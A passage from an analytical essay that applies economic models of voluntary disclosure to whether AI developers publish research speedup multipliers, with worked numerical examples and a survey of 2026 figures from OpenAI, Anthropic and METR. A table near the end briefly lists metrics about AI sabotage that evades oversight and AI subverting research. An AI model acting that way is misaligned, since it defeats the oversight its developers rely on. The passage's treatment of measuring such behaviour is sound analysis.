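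Competition from potential entrants can therefore make firms more open. Darrough concedes that the model is built in a way that gives entry disproportionate importance, and she accepts Verrecchia's criticism that such models exaggerate how useful bad news is for discouraging entrants. Verrecchia conjectured in 1983 that firms disclose more in less competitive industries. Cheynel and Ziv (2020), in *On Market Concentration and Disclosure*, find some support for this when the competition comes from existing rivals. They derive Verrecchia's disclosure cost from a model of competing firms instead of assuming it, and find that it rises with the number of competitors and with how easily customers can switch between products.

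In one of Suijs's equilibria, firms publish bad news as well as good, to keep an opponent from reacting. Suppose in the flat example that rivals react to any developer they believe is at 1.2x or above, and that this costs the developer $15 billion. In one equilibrium, developers between 1.2x and 2.4x stay silent and all the others publish. Rivals assume a silent developer is at 1.8x and react. Developers below 1.2x pay $6 billion to publish because it shows rivals that they are not worth reacting to.

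An AI developer's low multiplier would discourage entrants only if they took it as evidence about AI research in general. If a respected developer publishes 1.1x, a potential entrant might conclude that automating research hardly works yet. Or it might conclude that this developer is bad at automating research and easy to beat, which would encourage entry.

### How the type of competition matters

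Darrough's own model depends on a similar distinction. Two firms sell similar products, and each may have private news either about demand, which affects both firms, or about its own costs, which affect only that firm. The firms compete either by choosing how much to produce (Cournot competition) or by setting prices (Bertrand competition). Darrough asks which disclosure policy a firm would commit to before seeing its news.

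| | Firms choose quantities | Firms set prices |
|---|---|---|
| News about shared demand | hide | share |
| News about own cost | share | hide |

A small example shows why news about demand and news about cost lead to opposite policies when firms choose quantities. Two firms sell identical products at a price of 12 minus their total output, and each unit costs 3 to make. Each firm produces 3 units and earns a profit of 9.

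Suppose firm 1's cost falls to zero. If its rival is unaware and keeps producing 3 units, firm 1 maximizes its profit by producing 4.5 units and earns 20.25. If firm 1 reveals its new cost, the rival expects it to expand and cuts its own output to 2 units. Firm 1 then produces 5 units and earns 25.

Now suppose that demand improves, so that the price is 15 minus total output. If only firm 1 knows, it produces 4.5 units and earns 20.25, as in the first case. If it reveals the news, both firms produce 4 units and firm 1 earns 16. Revealing the news therefore lowers firm 1's profit by 4.25, whereas in the first case it raised profit by 4.75.

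When firms set prices, the results reverse. A rival that learns demand is strong raises its price, which helps both firms, but one that learns a competitor's costs are low expects the competitor to charge a low price and cuts its own.

Disclosing good news about a firm's own costs under quantity competition, or about shared demand under price competition, therefore has no proprietary cost, because it pleases investors and leads the rival to act in ways that help the firm. Darrough finds that in these two cases firms disclose all their news, good or bad, if they decide whether to disclose after seeing it and their rivals know they have some.

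In the other two cases, firms with extreme news at either end stay silent and those in the middle publish. The silent group must include both extremes because a firm whose news equals the group's average is indifferent about publishing. When firms compete on quantity and the news is about demand, they publish almost everything, and the small silent region in Darrough's version depends on the odd assumption that a firm can profit from negative output. When firms compete on price and the news is about costs, how much they publish depends on how similar their products are. In one set of calculations, they publish 99.8% of the time when substitutability is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 4.8% of the time when it is 0.99.

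Firms can hide news more easily if rivals hardly suspect it exists, as might be true of an overall speedup multiplier. Firms then tend to publish good news in the two cases where they would otherwise disclose everything, and bad news in the other two.

It is hard to say which case an AI developer is in, because it orders chips and data centres long in advance, which resembles choosing a quantity, but also competes on the price of access to its models. A high multiplier also suggests both that automating AI research works, which is useful to every developer, and that this developer is good at it, which is closer to news about its own costs. Under quantity competition, the first piece of news encourages rivals to expand and the second discourages them.

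Darrough treats costs as a matter of luck, but a speedup depends partly on the developer's own spending on research tools. Jiang and Xiong (2025), in *Disclosing Endogenous Cost Information*, study firms whose costs depend on their own investment and find that these firms tend to disclose their costs voluntarily under both types of competition. This finding weakens the case for expecting secrecy just because developers compete on price.

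### What a rival might do about a high figure

A rival that reads about a 2.8x speedup might build research agents of its own. The cost to the publisher depends on how much the figure surprises the rival. A rival that expected 1.5x at best may change its plans, but one already spending all it can on research agents won't. The first developer to publish a high figure should therefore bear most of this cost, because a second such figure would surprise few rivals.

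A rival could also move computing power into research from other uses. That would shrink the publisher's lead and so raise the cost of publishing, though a rival that takes the computing power from its customers may lose some of them to the publisher. A rival would not necessarily respond this way. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that each choose what share of their computing power goes to making AI more capable. Arriving sooner improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three.

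When one lab in Gan's baseline cuts its research share from 50% to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs only to 35%. When one lab speeds up slightly, its rivals' response depends on the ratio of the prize to what each lab's business is worth without it. With N labs, rivals speed up too if this ratio is above N(N − 2), and slow down if it is below. The cut-off is 3 for three labs and 8 for four. Gan's baseline has three labs and a ratio of exactly 3, so rivals don't respond to small changes.

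Gan's formula also implies that, at this ratio, a lab has the strongest incentive to hurry when all three labs are level. If a rival's lead reduced a lab's chance of winning from one in three to one in five, the incentive would weaken by about a tenth, so news of a large lead could make a lab hurry less. The labs in the model respond to each other's research shares, not to published speedups, and the numbers are illustrative. The model is therefore mainly a reason not to assume that rivals will always race harder.

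Rivals may also respond by trying to poach staff, since a high multiplier suggests that a developer's researchers know something valuable. The developer then loses people or pays more to keep them. Raising the pay of 500 researchers by $2 million a year each would cost $3 billion over three years. But rivals can already find good researchers without a speedup figure, and the figure also helps the developer recruit, so the net cost could be small or negative.

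Finally, a rival that decides it cannot catch a developer whose research runs 2.8 times as fast may cancel a planned model or move into a different market. The publisher then gains from the reaction, as firm 1 did when it revealed its low cost. Suppose rivals retreat when they see a figure of 2.8x or more, and this is worth $8 billion to the publisher. A 2.8x developer would fetch $30 billion by publishing, even after the $6 billion cost, so the fastest developers would all publish. The threshold would return to 2.2x, and the price of a silent developer to $16 billion. However, a developer at 2.79x would fetch only $21.9 billion by publishing its true figure, so it would have a strong incentive to round up.

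A developer usually has to decide whether to publish before it knows how rivals will react. Suppose the developer and its investors expect rivals either to fight, which would cost it $8 billion, or to retreat, which would earn it $8 billion. The fastest developers stay silent only if the expected cost is at least about $5.2 billion, which requires at least an 83% chance that rivals will fight. At a 75% chance, the expected cost is $4 billion, and every developer with a speedup above 2.2x publishes.

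## How a harmless total can reveal a secret component

In the models so far, a developer has one piece of news and either publishes it or keeps it secret. A real developer knows several things, such as its aggregate multiplier, the gain from coding tools anyone can buy, and the gain from a method nobody else has. It might hope to publish the first and keep the last secret. The accounting researcher Ronald Dye studied firms that hold both harmless and harmful information, and his work suggests that this plan may fail because rivals can use the harmless part to work out the rest.

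### Dye's selective disclosure

In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye (1986) models a manager who has both proprietary information, whose disclosure lowers the present value of the firm's cash flows, and nonproprietary information, whose disclosure does not. The manager can disclose all of this information, part of it, or none, and outsiders can verify the announcements. Dye set out to explain why managers disclose selectively, when most theories of the time predicted full disclosure.

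A manager may hold back a harmless fact because a rival could use it to estimate a harmful one. In his 2001 survey, Verrecchia cites Dye for the point that costly disclosure may inhibit costless disclosure when the two are interdependent. If the proprietary and nonproprietary information were unrelated, publishing the nonproprietary part would cost nothing, so unraveling would force the manager to disclose it. The manager would then weigh disclosing the proprietary part against its cost, as in Verrecchia's model.

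In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye defined proprietary information slightly differently, as information whose disclosure could change the firm's future earnings in either direction. News that raises profits by scaring off a competitor is proprietary under this definition but not under the 1986 one. Dye's example of nonproprietary information is a forecast of annual earnings, because disclosing it would move the share price without affecting the earnings.

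Whether an aggregate multiplier is harmless to disclose depends on what rivals can work out by combining it with what they already know. A 2.4x figure that is nonproprietary one year could therefore be proprietary the next, if rivals have learned more by then.

Dye's assumption that announcements are verifiable fits some speedup figures better than others. He defends it by pointing out that managers learn about their firms from reading and drafting budgets, which an auditor could inspect. Outsiders can check the gain from widely available tools by trying them, but they would probably have to watch a private method in use to check its gain.

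### What a total reveals about one of its parts

The numbers in this example are invented, and applying Dye's idea to speedup figures is an inference. A developer's multiplier is 1 plus two gains, one from methods every developer knows and one from a method only this developer has. Before any announcement, a rival expects each gain to be 0.5, so it expects a multiplier of 2x. The gains are independent and follow bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. In units of 0.2, each gain has a variance of 1 and the total has a variance of 2.

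The developer then publishes a multiplier of 2.4x. The rival now knows that the gains add up to 0.4 more than it expected, but not which gain is responsible. It was equally unsure about both, so its best guess is to split the surprise evenly and put each gain at 0.7. In general, if U is the secret gain and T is the total,

best estimate of U = E[U] + (cov(U, T) / var(T)) × (T − E[T])

variance left = var(U) − cov(U, T)² / var(T)

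The covariance, cov(U, T), is 1 here, because the total rises one for one with the secret gain and the known gain is unrelated to it. The variance left is therefore 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, so the rival has lost half its uncertainty about the secret gain even though the developer has not mentioned it. The rival's typical error falls by less, from 0.2 to about 0.14.

If the developer publishes the breakdown, say 0.5 from known methods and 0.9 from the private one, no uncertainty is left.

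How much the total reveals depends on how well the rival understands the other component.

| Rival's variance for the known gain | Share of uncertainty about the secret gain removed by the total |
|---|---|
| 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 80% |
| 0 | 100% |

The bottom half of the table is probably more realistic, because rivals use the known methods too. A rival can measure how much a popular coding tool speeds up its own researchers and assume that the publisher gains about the same. If this cuts the rival's variance for the known gain from 1 to 0.25, learning the total removes 80% of its uncertainty about the secret gain. For a journalist who has run no such tests, the same total removes only 50%.

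Cheynel and Levine model a similar effect among stock traders. Traders who already have some private information can combine it with a public announcement to form a more precise picture, which Cheynel and Levine call completing a mosaic. This helps explain why many studies find that public disclosure is associated with a wider gap between informed and uninformed traders. In the example, the journalist and the rival knew equally little about the secret gain before the announcement, but the rival knows more afterwards.

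The assumption that the two gains are independent is also doubtful. A developer with excellent engineers may get more out of both kinds of method. If the gains have a correlation of 0.5, the total removes 75% of the uncertainty about the secret gain, and the known gain alone removes 25%. Or the private method might take over work that the known tools would otherwise have sped up. If the correlation is −0.5, the total removes only 25%.

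A total reveals less about each part when it has many parts. If ten independent gains of equal variance make up the multiplier, publishing the multiplier removes only 10% of a rival's uncertainty about any one of them. Even a rival who learned the exact size of the secret gain would not know from it what the method is.

### When a second harmless figure completes the calculation

Suppose the developer publishes 2.4x without a breakdown. A few months later its sales team, hoping to interest customers in coding tools, publishes a study showing that widely available tools account for 0.5 of the company's research speedup. Since the gains are independent, the study alone reveals nothing about the secret gain. But anyone who remembers the earlier announcement can calculate the secret gain as 2.4 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.9, so the rival now knows as much as if the developer had published the breakdown.

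| What the developer has published | Variance left in the secret gain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Gain from known methods | 1 |
| Total | 0.5 |
| Both, in either order | 0 |

The cost of publishing a figure therefore depends on what is already public. Suppose a developer loses $6 billion if rivals learn its secret gain exactly, and proportionally less if they resolve only part of their uncertainty about it. Publishing the total first costs $3 billion, and adding the study costs another $3 billion. In the reverse order, the study costs nothing and the total costs the full $6 billion.

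In the flat example, raising the cost of publishing from $3 billion to $6 billion raises the threshold from 1.6x to 2.2x. If every developer had released a study of this kind, a developer with a 2.0x multiplier would keep it private, though it would have published it before. The sales team would have had no reason to foresee this, because its study revealed nothing secret at the time.

The second figure can come from outside the developer. A company that sells coding tools might publish how much its tools speed up a typical research team, or academics might measure this in an experiment. The figure can also come from the developer's own past announcements. If the developer reported 1.5x in the spring and 2.4x in the autumn, and no important new tools came on the market in between, rivals will attribute much of the extra 0.9 to something private.

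Figures for different parts of a company can have the same effect. Suppose one office uses the private method half as much as the rest of the company, gets half the gain from it, and reports a speedup of 1.95x. A rival who knows how the office works can double the difference between 2.4x and 1.95x, which is 0.45, to get the private method's full gain of 0.9. Any two figures that combine the two gains in different known proportions are enough to calculate both, because they give two equations with two unknowns. A second figure with the same proportions adds nothing unless the first measurement was imprecise.

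Governments face a version of this problem with official secrets. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter largely reproduced from a 1992 article, discusses whether officials should ever classify a collection of individually unclassified items. One of its premises is that officials should classify only information that warrants protection and that they can keep from an adversary. The gain from known methods fails the second test, because rivals can work it out. A cautious developer should therefore treat that gain as already public when deciding whether to publish its total. In the example, this means expecting a cost closer to $6 billion than to $3 billion.

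### Why the subtraction may go wrong

Rivals can rarely subtract this neatly. Researchers have compared a total with its known parts for a related quantity, the efficiency of training language models, and found the two hard to reconcile. Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find where this gain came from. They took a small modern model, removed well-known improvements, and measured how much more computing power it then needed to do equally well.

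The improvements they tested explained a factor of less than 10. They estimated from other research that further known innovations explained another factor of less than 10. Multiplied together, these come to less than 100, which leaves a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

If the 22,000x had come from a single company, a rival doing this arithmetic might have concluded that the company had a remarkable secret, but the explanation Gundlach and colleagues propose is mostly public knowledge. In 2017 the field began to move from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grows with computing power, so tests on small models understate it. By their extrapolation, this switch and a later change in how developers balanced model size against training data account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic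 scale. They also cite Whitfill's argument that the total may be about ten times too high, which would cut the unexplained factor from 220 to 22.

A rival can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real secret. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9x gain when they combined the improvements they had tested, whereas multiplying the individual gains had predicted 21.7x. Suppose a developer announces a total efficiency gain of 30x, and a rival divides it by 21.7 to estimate the secret part. The rival would get about 1.4x and might ignore it. If the known improvements together give only 7.9x, the secret part is about 3.8x.

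Research tools probably overlap in the same way. An agent that writes code ten times faster saves less time if another tool has already made half the code unnecessary. Errors in measuring the total would protect the developer further. In the two-component example, if the measurement error had variance 1, a rival that knew the other gain exactly would still have half its original uncertainty about the secret one.

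A rival can weaken this protection by testing the known tools in combination. The protection disappears if the developer publishes a careful breakdown, because the developer, unlike a rival, can switch off its private method and measure the difference with everything else in place. In practice, a breakdown may therefore reveal much more than a total together with a separate study of known tools, although the two reveal the same information in the simple example.

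### Choosing between silence, the total and the breakdown

In Verrecchia's model, firms publish either everything they know or nothing. Dye's theory lets a single firm publish part of what it knows, but most later models have kept Verrecchia's simpler choice. Even the framework of Bertomeu and colleagues, which includes most of the commonly used models of voluntary disclosure, allows firms only to reveal their private information or stay silent.

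The flat example shows how much the middle option can matter. Suppose investors care only about the total, and publishing it costs $3 billion while publishing the breakdown costs $6 billion.

| | Breakdown or silence only | Total also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for publishing | 2.2x | 1.6x |
| Share silent | 60% | 30% |
| Price of a silent developer | $16 billion | $13 billion |
| Average price of all developers | $17.6 billion | $17.9 billion |

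If developers can publish the total alone, more of them publish something, but none publishes the breakdown, because it costs $3 billion more and adds nothing to the price. A developer at 2.1x, which would otherwise stay silent and be worth $16 billion to investors, publishes its total and is worth $18 billion. A developer at 1.5x stays silent in both cases but loses $3 billion, because the developers that stay silent now have lower speedups on average.

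If the total were not linked to the secret gain, publishing it would do a developer no harm, and every developer would publish it. The 30% who don't publish it are withholding a figure that is harmless in itself, as Dye's theory suggests some firms will.

The advantage of the middle option depends heavily on the assumption that half the information does half the damage. A rival deciding whether to search for a private method might need only a rough idea of its value. If an estimate of 0.7 is enough to start the search, disclosing the total does nearly as much damage as disclosing the breakdown, and the developer faces something close to Verrecchia's choice.

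Investors may also care where the speedup comes from, since rivals will soon match any gain from tools they can buy. Suppose investors pay $20 billion for each 1.0 of secret gain and nothing for the known gain. Every developer in a group has already published a total of 2.4x, and publishing the breakdown would cost each of them another $3 billion. From the total alone, investors would estimate each secret gain at 0.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.14, which is equivalent to $2.8 billion.

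Applying Verrecchia's equation for a bell curve to the breakdown instead of the total gives a threshold of about 0.785 for the secret gain. About 73% of these developers therefore withhold the breakdown, and investors take its absence to mean a secret gain of about 0.64. A developer with a secret gain of 0.9 publishes the breakdown, because it is worth $15 billion with the breakdown and $12.7 billion without. A developer with a secret gain of 0.75 withholds it, even though its gain is above the 0.7 expected from the total. If investors paid only $10 billion for each 1.0 of secret gain, about 98% would withhold the breakdown.

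Rivals can also draw inferences from a missing breakdown. In the $20 billion case, the omission rules out the largest secret gains, which cuts rivals' remaining variance from 0.5 to about 0.26. That makes withholding less valuable, so the true share of developers that withhold would be somewhat below 73%.

A developer might try to convey the size of its secret gain in another way. Bertomeu and colleagues mention that managers can signal good news by keeping a larger stake in what they are selling or by investing more. Founders who refuse to sell any shares, even at a high price, may persuade investors that the company has something valuable. But rivals can see this too, and the refusal reflects everything the founders know, not just the secret gain.

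Some evidence suggests that firms withhold information that would help competitors while continuing to publish other things. *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure* studies what happened when US state courts adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which can stop an employee from joining a competitor if the new job would use the old employer's secrets. Firms responded by disclosing less about who their customers were. Presumably, published names had become more useful to rivals that could no longer hire people who knew the customers.

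The effect was stronger where new competitors threatened to enter and among firms that relied less on outside financing. The second result suggests that firms that need investors' money reveal more than they would like to, and many AI developers need a great deal of it. However, a customer's name is more directly useful to another company than the size of a secret gain is.

Firms have also objected to breaking down their totals. *Proprietary Costs, Agency Costs, and the Heterogeneity in the Economic Consequences* examines a change in US accounting rules that made companies report results for finer divisions of their business. Some of the companies that lobbied against the change said it would put them at a competitive disadvantage, but this is weak evidence of real harm, since a breakdown can also embarrass managers by exposing a division that loses money. Einhorn (2005), in *The Nature of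 the Interaction between Mandatory and Voluntary Disclosures*, uses the choice between combined and separate figures to illustrate how the information firms must publish affects what they volunteer.

A developer that wants to publish a total safely can also choose how to calculate it. *Strategic Accounting Choice and the Effects of Alternative Financial Reporting* (Dye, 1985) assumes that firms choose their accounting methods partly to protect proprietary information. A developer could similarly average its speedup over staff who never use the private method, or over a period that began before the method existed. Either average would be accurate and reveal less about the secret gain, but it would understate how fast the best-equipped researchers now work.

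### Why the public and rivals want the same breakdown

A multiplier of 2.4x is hard for the public to interpret without a breakdown. If most of the gain comes from known methods, other developers are probably speeding up too, and AI progress as a whole may be faster than people expected. If most of it comes from a private method, one company is pulling ahead. In the two-component example, the speedup available to the rest of the industry is 1 plus the known gain. A reader who sees only the total would estimate this at 1.7x, but the breakdown could show that it is 1.5x or 1.9x.

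Once the total is public, disclosing the known gain also reveals the secret one, because rivals can subtract the known gain from the total. They can do this even if the developer doesn't name the method. A percentage reveals just as much. If the total gain is 1.4 and the developer says that about 64% of it comes from its own methods, rivals can calculate that the secret gain is about 0.9.

But the breakdown may do little extra harm if rivals are already well informed. A rival that has tested the known tools loses 80% of its uncertainty when it sees the total, so the breakdown removes only the last 20%. If the damage is proportional to the uncertainty removed, publishing the total costs the developer $4.8 billion and adding the breakdown costs only another $1.2 billion. For the public, the breakdown removes the remaining half of its original uncertainty. A developer that publishes its total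 but keeps the breakdown secret may therefore be hiding more from the public than from its competitors.

The developer could instead publish only the gain from known methods. If the gains are independent, rivals learn nothing useful from this figure, while the public still learns that the rest of the industry could be working at 1.5x. But investors have little reason to reward the disclosure, since every competitor shares the advantage it describes. It also leaves out the developer's own speed, which the public would most want to know if that developer were in front.

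## Overall speedup figures: what developers publish and what it costs them

In the examples so far, a developer has one multiplier and decides whether to publish it. Most figures that real developers published in 2026 instead describe how much they use AI in their research, which is easier to measure than how much faster the research goes. Anthropic appears to be the only large developer to have published anything close to an aggregate multiplier, and in August it said only that the number was below 2x.

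### Measures of activity

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, posted on 6 September 2026, compares the amount of work done by people and by AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps. An "agent-workday" is eight hours of one agent running. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At that rate, if 100 researchers each work eight hours, their agents run for 2,480 hours that day. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the researchers' total working time.

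A ratio of 3.1 does not mean that research goes 3.1 times as fast, because eight hours of agent work that a researcher throws away count the same as eight hours that improve a model. The ratio also rises if someone starts four agents on a job that needed one.

OpenAI also measured how often agents succeed. It used an AI classifier to judge researchers' sessions, left out those with an unclear outcome, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need for them. Over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that this was according to OpenAI's own metrics. The need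 for intervention is compatible with OpenAI's claim because its definition includes human direction.

OpenAI does not publish an overall speedup multiplier. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown, and it expects overall progress to lag behind its activity metrics. It plans to keep publishing while "balancing the need to protect security and proprietary information", but does not specify which information it means.

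The figures in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, vary much more in size.

| Figure | What it measures | Anthropic's caveat |
|---|---|---|
| 52x | How much Claude Mythos Preview sped up code that trains a small model, April 2026 | Depends on how inefficient the starting code was |
| 8x | Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | Almost certainly overstates the productivity gain |
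| 4x | Research staff's median estimate of their output with AI against without it, March 2026 | True gain probably somewhat lower |
| Over 80% | Share of merged code written by Claude, May 2026 | Some of the rest was not written by people either |

The 52x figure measures speed on one task, a test that Anthropic repeats for each new model. Claude Opus 4 reached about 3x a year earlier. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

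The 4x figure comes from a poll of 130 people and is closest to a measure of output per researcher. It covers only projects they would have worked on anyway, so it leaves out work that nobody would have started without AI. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of software errors, and the engineer in charge thought this work would have taken a person four years. Counting those four years as time saved would greatly overstate the speedup, but leaving the fixes out understates it by treating them as worthless.

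Google's best-known figure is also a share of code. Chan and colleagues cite an earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, in which Alphabet, Google's parent company, said AI generated 50% of new code. This figure covers all of Google, not just AI research, and a share of code is weak evidence of speed. If AI writes 80% of a company's code, the company produces five times as much code as before if people still write as much as they did, but no more than before if they write only a fifth as much.

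In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added a broader measure of how much of its research AI performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, this R&D Automation Index uses a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Anthropic rated its own work by examining Slack messages and other internal records. It found that Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" refers to AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

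The 26% figure is compatible with very different speedups. Suppose the percentages are shares of the time the work used to take. If the 26% that Claude leads takes no time now and AI doesn't speed up the rest, research goes 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If AI also doubles the speed of the 64% at AL3, research goes about 2.4 times as fast.

### Anthropic's overall multiplier

Anthropic has a particular reason to estimate its overall speed, because its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules it wrote for itself, includes a threshold for automating AI research. Chan and colleagues quote the threshold as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", a 2x speedup. In July 2026, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes its tests of the model, that the model did not cross the threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration".

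Anthropic's public statements then became more specific. In August, it credited AI with a significant speedup of its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated the speedup at 1.5x or more, according to the commentator thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7x, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

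METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data and published its own estimate on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae reports the result as a speedup of about 2x, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x. The estimate is relative to Anthropic's pace between March 2024 and October 2025 and covers only well-specified tasks.

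The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes the main evidence. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests of AI ability into one number. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This ratio measures the speed of AI progress, but AI did not necessarily cause all of the increase. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, but is very uncertain. On that guess, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7x (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). The ratio may also be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, or because progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow.

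Staff gave a much higher figure in informal Slack polls and interviews. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual gains do not add up to a gain for the whole company. The baselines also differ, because METR compared the current pace with a period when researchers were already using AI tools. Even so, 12x and 1.9x can both be right, because by Amdahl's law, making about 52% of the work 12 times faster makes the whole 1.9 times faster.

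Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published a comparable multiplier. Anthropic has urged other leading developers to publish measurements like its own, according to Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*. Outsiders can't easily tell whether these companies are withholding a multiplier or have never calculated one. Google has been selective about publishing related results. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, a review from late 2025, thezvi complained that Google described tests of its Gemini 3 Pro model without giving the results, and that Anthropic sometimes did the same. Most of those were safety tests, so the missing results are weak evidence about speedup figures.

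### How sensitive each figure seems to outsiders

Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of all fourteen of their metrics and give reasons, though the ratings are judgements and not measured costs.

| Metric | Sensitivity | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on tests of research skill | Low | Companies with strong results will probably share them |
| Staff-reported productivity gains | Low | Subjective, so of limited use to competitors |
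| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Low to moderate | Could undercut marketing or alarm the public |
| Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage by AI | Low to moderate | Details could reveal ways to attack |
| Tests for AI acting against its developer's intentions | Low to moderate | Bad scores reflect poorly on products |
| Yearly gains in compute efficiency | Low to moderate | Lagging companies would reveal their position |
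| How researchers spend their time | Low to moderate | Detailed data could reveal priorities |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Moderate | Reveals the structure of spending, but no techniques |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Moderate to high | Could raise safety concerns |
| Incidents of AI subverting research | Moderate to high | Could reveal vulnerabilities and undermine confidence |
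| Researchers' headcount and performance | Moderate to high | Staff goals could reveal research strategy |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Moderate to high | Could reveal security practices |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | High | Reveals strategy and how the company decides |
| Distribution of computing power | High | Reveals resources and research productivity |

The list doesn't include an aggregate speedup multiplier. The closest metrics are the staff surveys and compute efficiency, which measures how much less computing power a developer needs each year to reach the same performance. By analogy with these, a multiplier's proprietary cost would be between low and moderate. Chan and colleagues expect leading companies to publish efficiency gains to attract customers and staff, and lagging ones to hesitate. That hesitation would not necessarily reflect a proprietary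 cost.

Many of the other reasons have little to do with rivals. Incidents in which AI subverts research could drive away customers, and permission lists could help attackers. Both metrics are rated higher than compute efficiency, even though a competitor could learn less from them about speeding up research. The two metrics rated high are most directly about strategy, but Anthropic has published some information about the second, including the share of its research computing that goes to safety.

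Staff surveys get a low rating because competitors learn little from subjective answers, but investors learn little from them too. Suppose both groups learn half as much from a survey as from an exact multiplier. In the flat example, where multipliers are spread evenly from 1x to 3x and each 1.0 is worth $10 billion, a survey then moves the share price half as far and costs $3 billion to publish instead of $6 billion. The threshold for publishing is still 2.2x, so 60% of developers stay silent, as they do with exact figures. A survey is therefore more likely to be published than an exact figure only if its vagueness reduces what competitors learn by more than it reduces what investors learn.

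### What a rival learns from the total

A rival that knows Anthropic's research is going 1.9 times as fast still doesn't know which tools to build. It could also have worked out part of the overall speedup by plotting the test scores of released models against their release dates. The largest rivals have their own evidence too. OpenAI says that by mid-August its median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 a day of AI computing at the prices it charges customers, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. A company that uses agents this heavily probably doesn't need Anthropic's figure to be convinced that agents are worthwhile.

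Anthropic seems to have set the same limit on disclosure. It let METR publish METR's highest-level conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that sharing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster.

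A round total was acceptable, but Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

A high total speedup figure can still be useful to a rival that has not yet committed to automating its research. Suppose such a rival could spend $5 billion on research agents, and each 1.0 of speedup above 1x is worth $10 billion to it. If it expects a 1.3x speedup, the gain is worth $3 billion and it does not invest. If it then reads that a competitor has reached 1.9x and expects the same for itself, the gain is worth $9 billion and it invests. A rival that already expected 1.6x would have invested anyway. A rival that doubts it could get even half of the competitor's gain without knowing the methods would still not invest, because half the gain is worth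 only $4.5 billion.

The total surprised some well-informed people. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, so developers that use AI less intensively may have been surprised too. thezvi was not surprised, because he thought the leading companies had been saying much the same thing for some time.

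The danger to Anthropic in publishing its overall speedup figure probably comes less from OpenAI than from companies further behind, and it is serious only if those companies have the computing power and staff to catch up. Anthropic was the first to publish a high figure, so it has probably already suffered most of the harm.

An overall speedup figure can also reveal information about future products. According to Infobae, METR's figure was higher than the 1.7x in the Haiku card because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released. By comparing the two figures, a rival can infer that the unreleased models are better than the trend in the released ones would suggest. That could help the rival decide when to launch its next model, even if it learns nothing about automation.

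### Why publish modest figures?

In Verrecchia's model, a developer publishes only if its news is good enough to justify the cost of disclosing it. Neither "Not yet by a factor of 2" nor the finding that over half of agents' longer successes needed human help seems good enough.

The simplest explanation is that these figures cost little to publish. In the flat example, if publishing costs only $1 billion, the threshold is 1.2x and nine in ten developers publish, including many with mediocre speedups. The low ratings for surveys and test scores also support this explanation.

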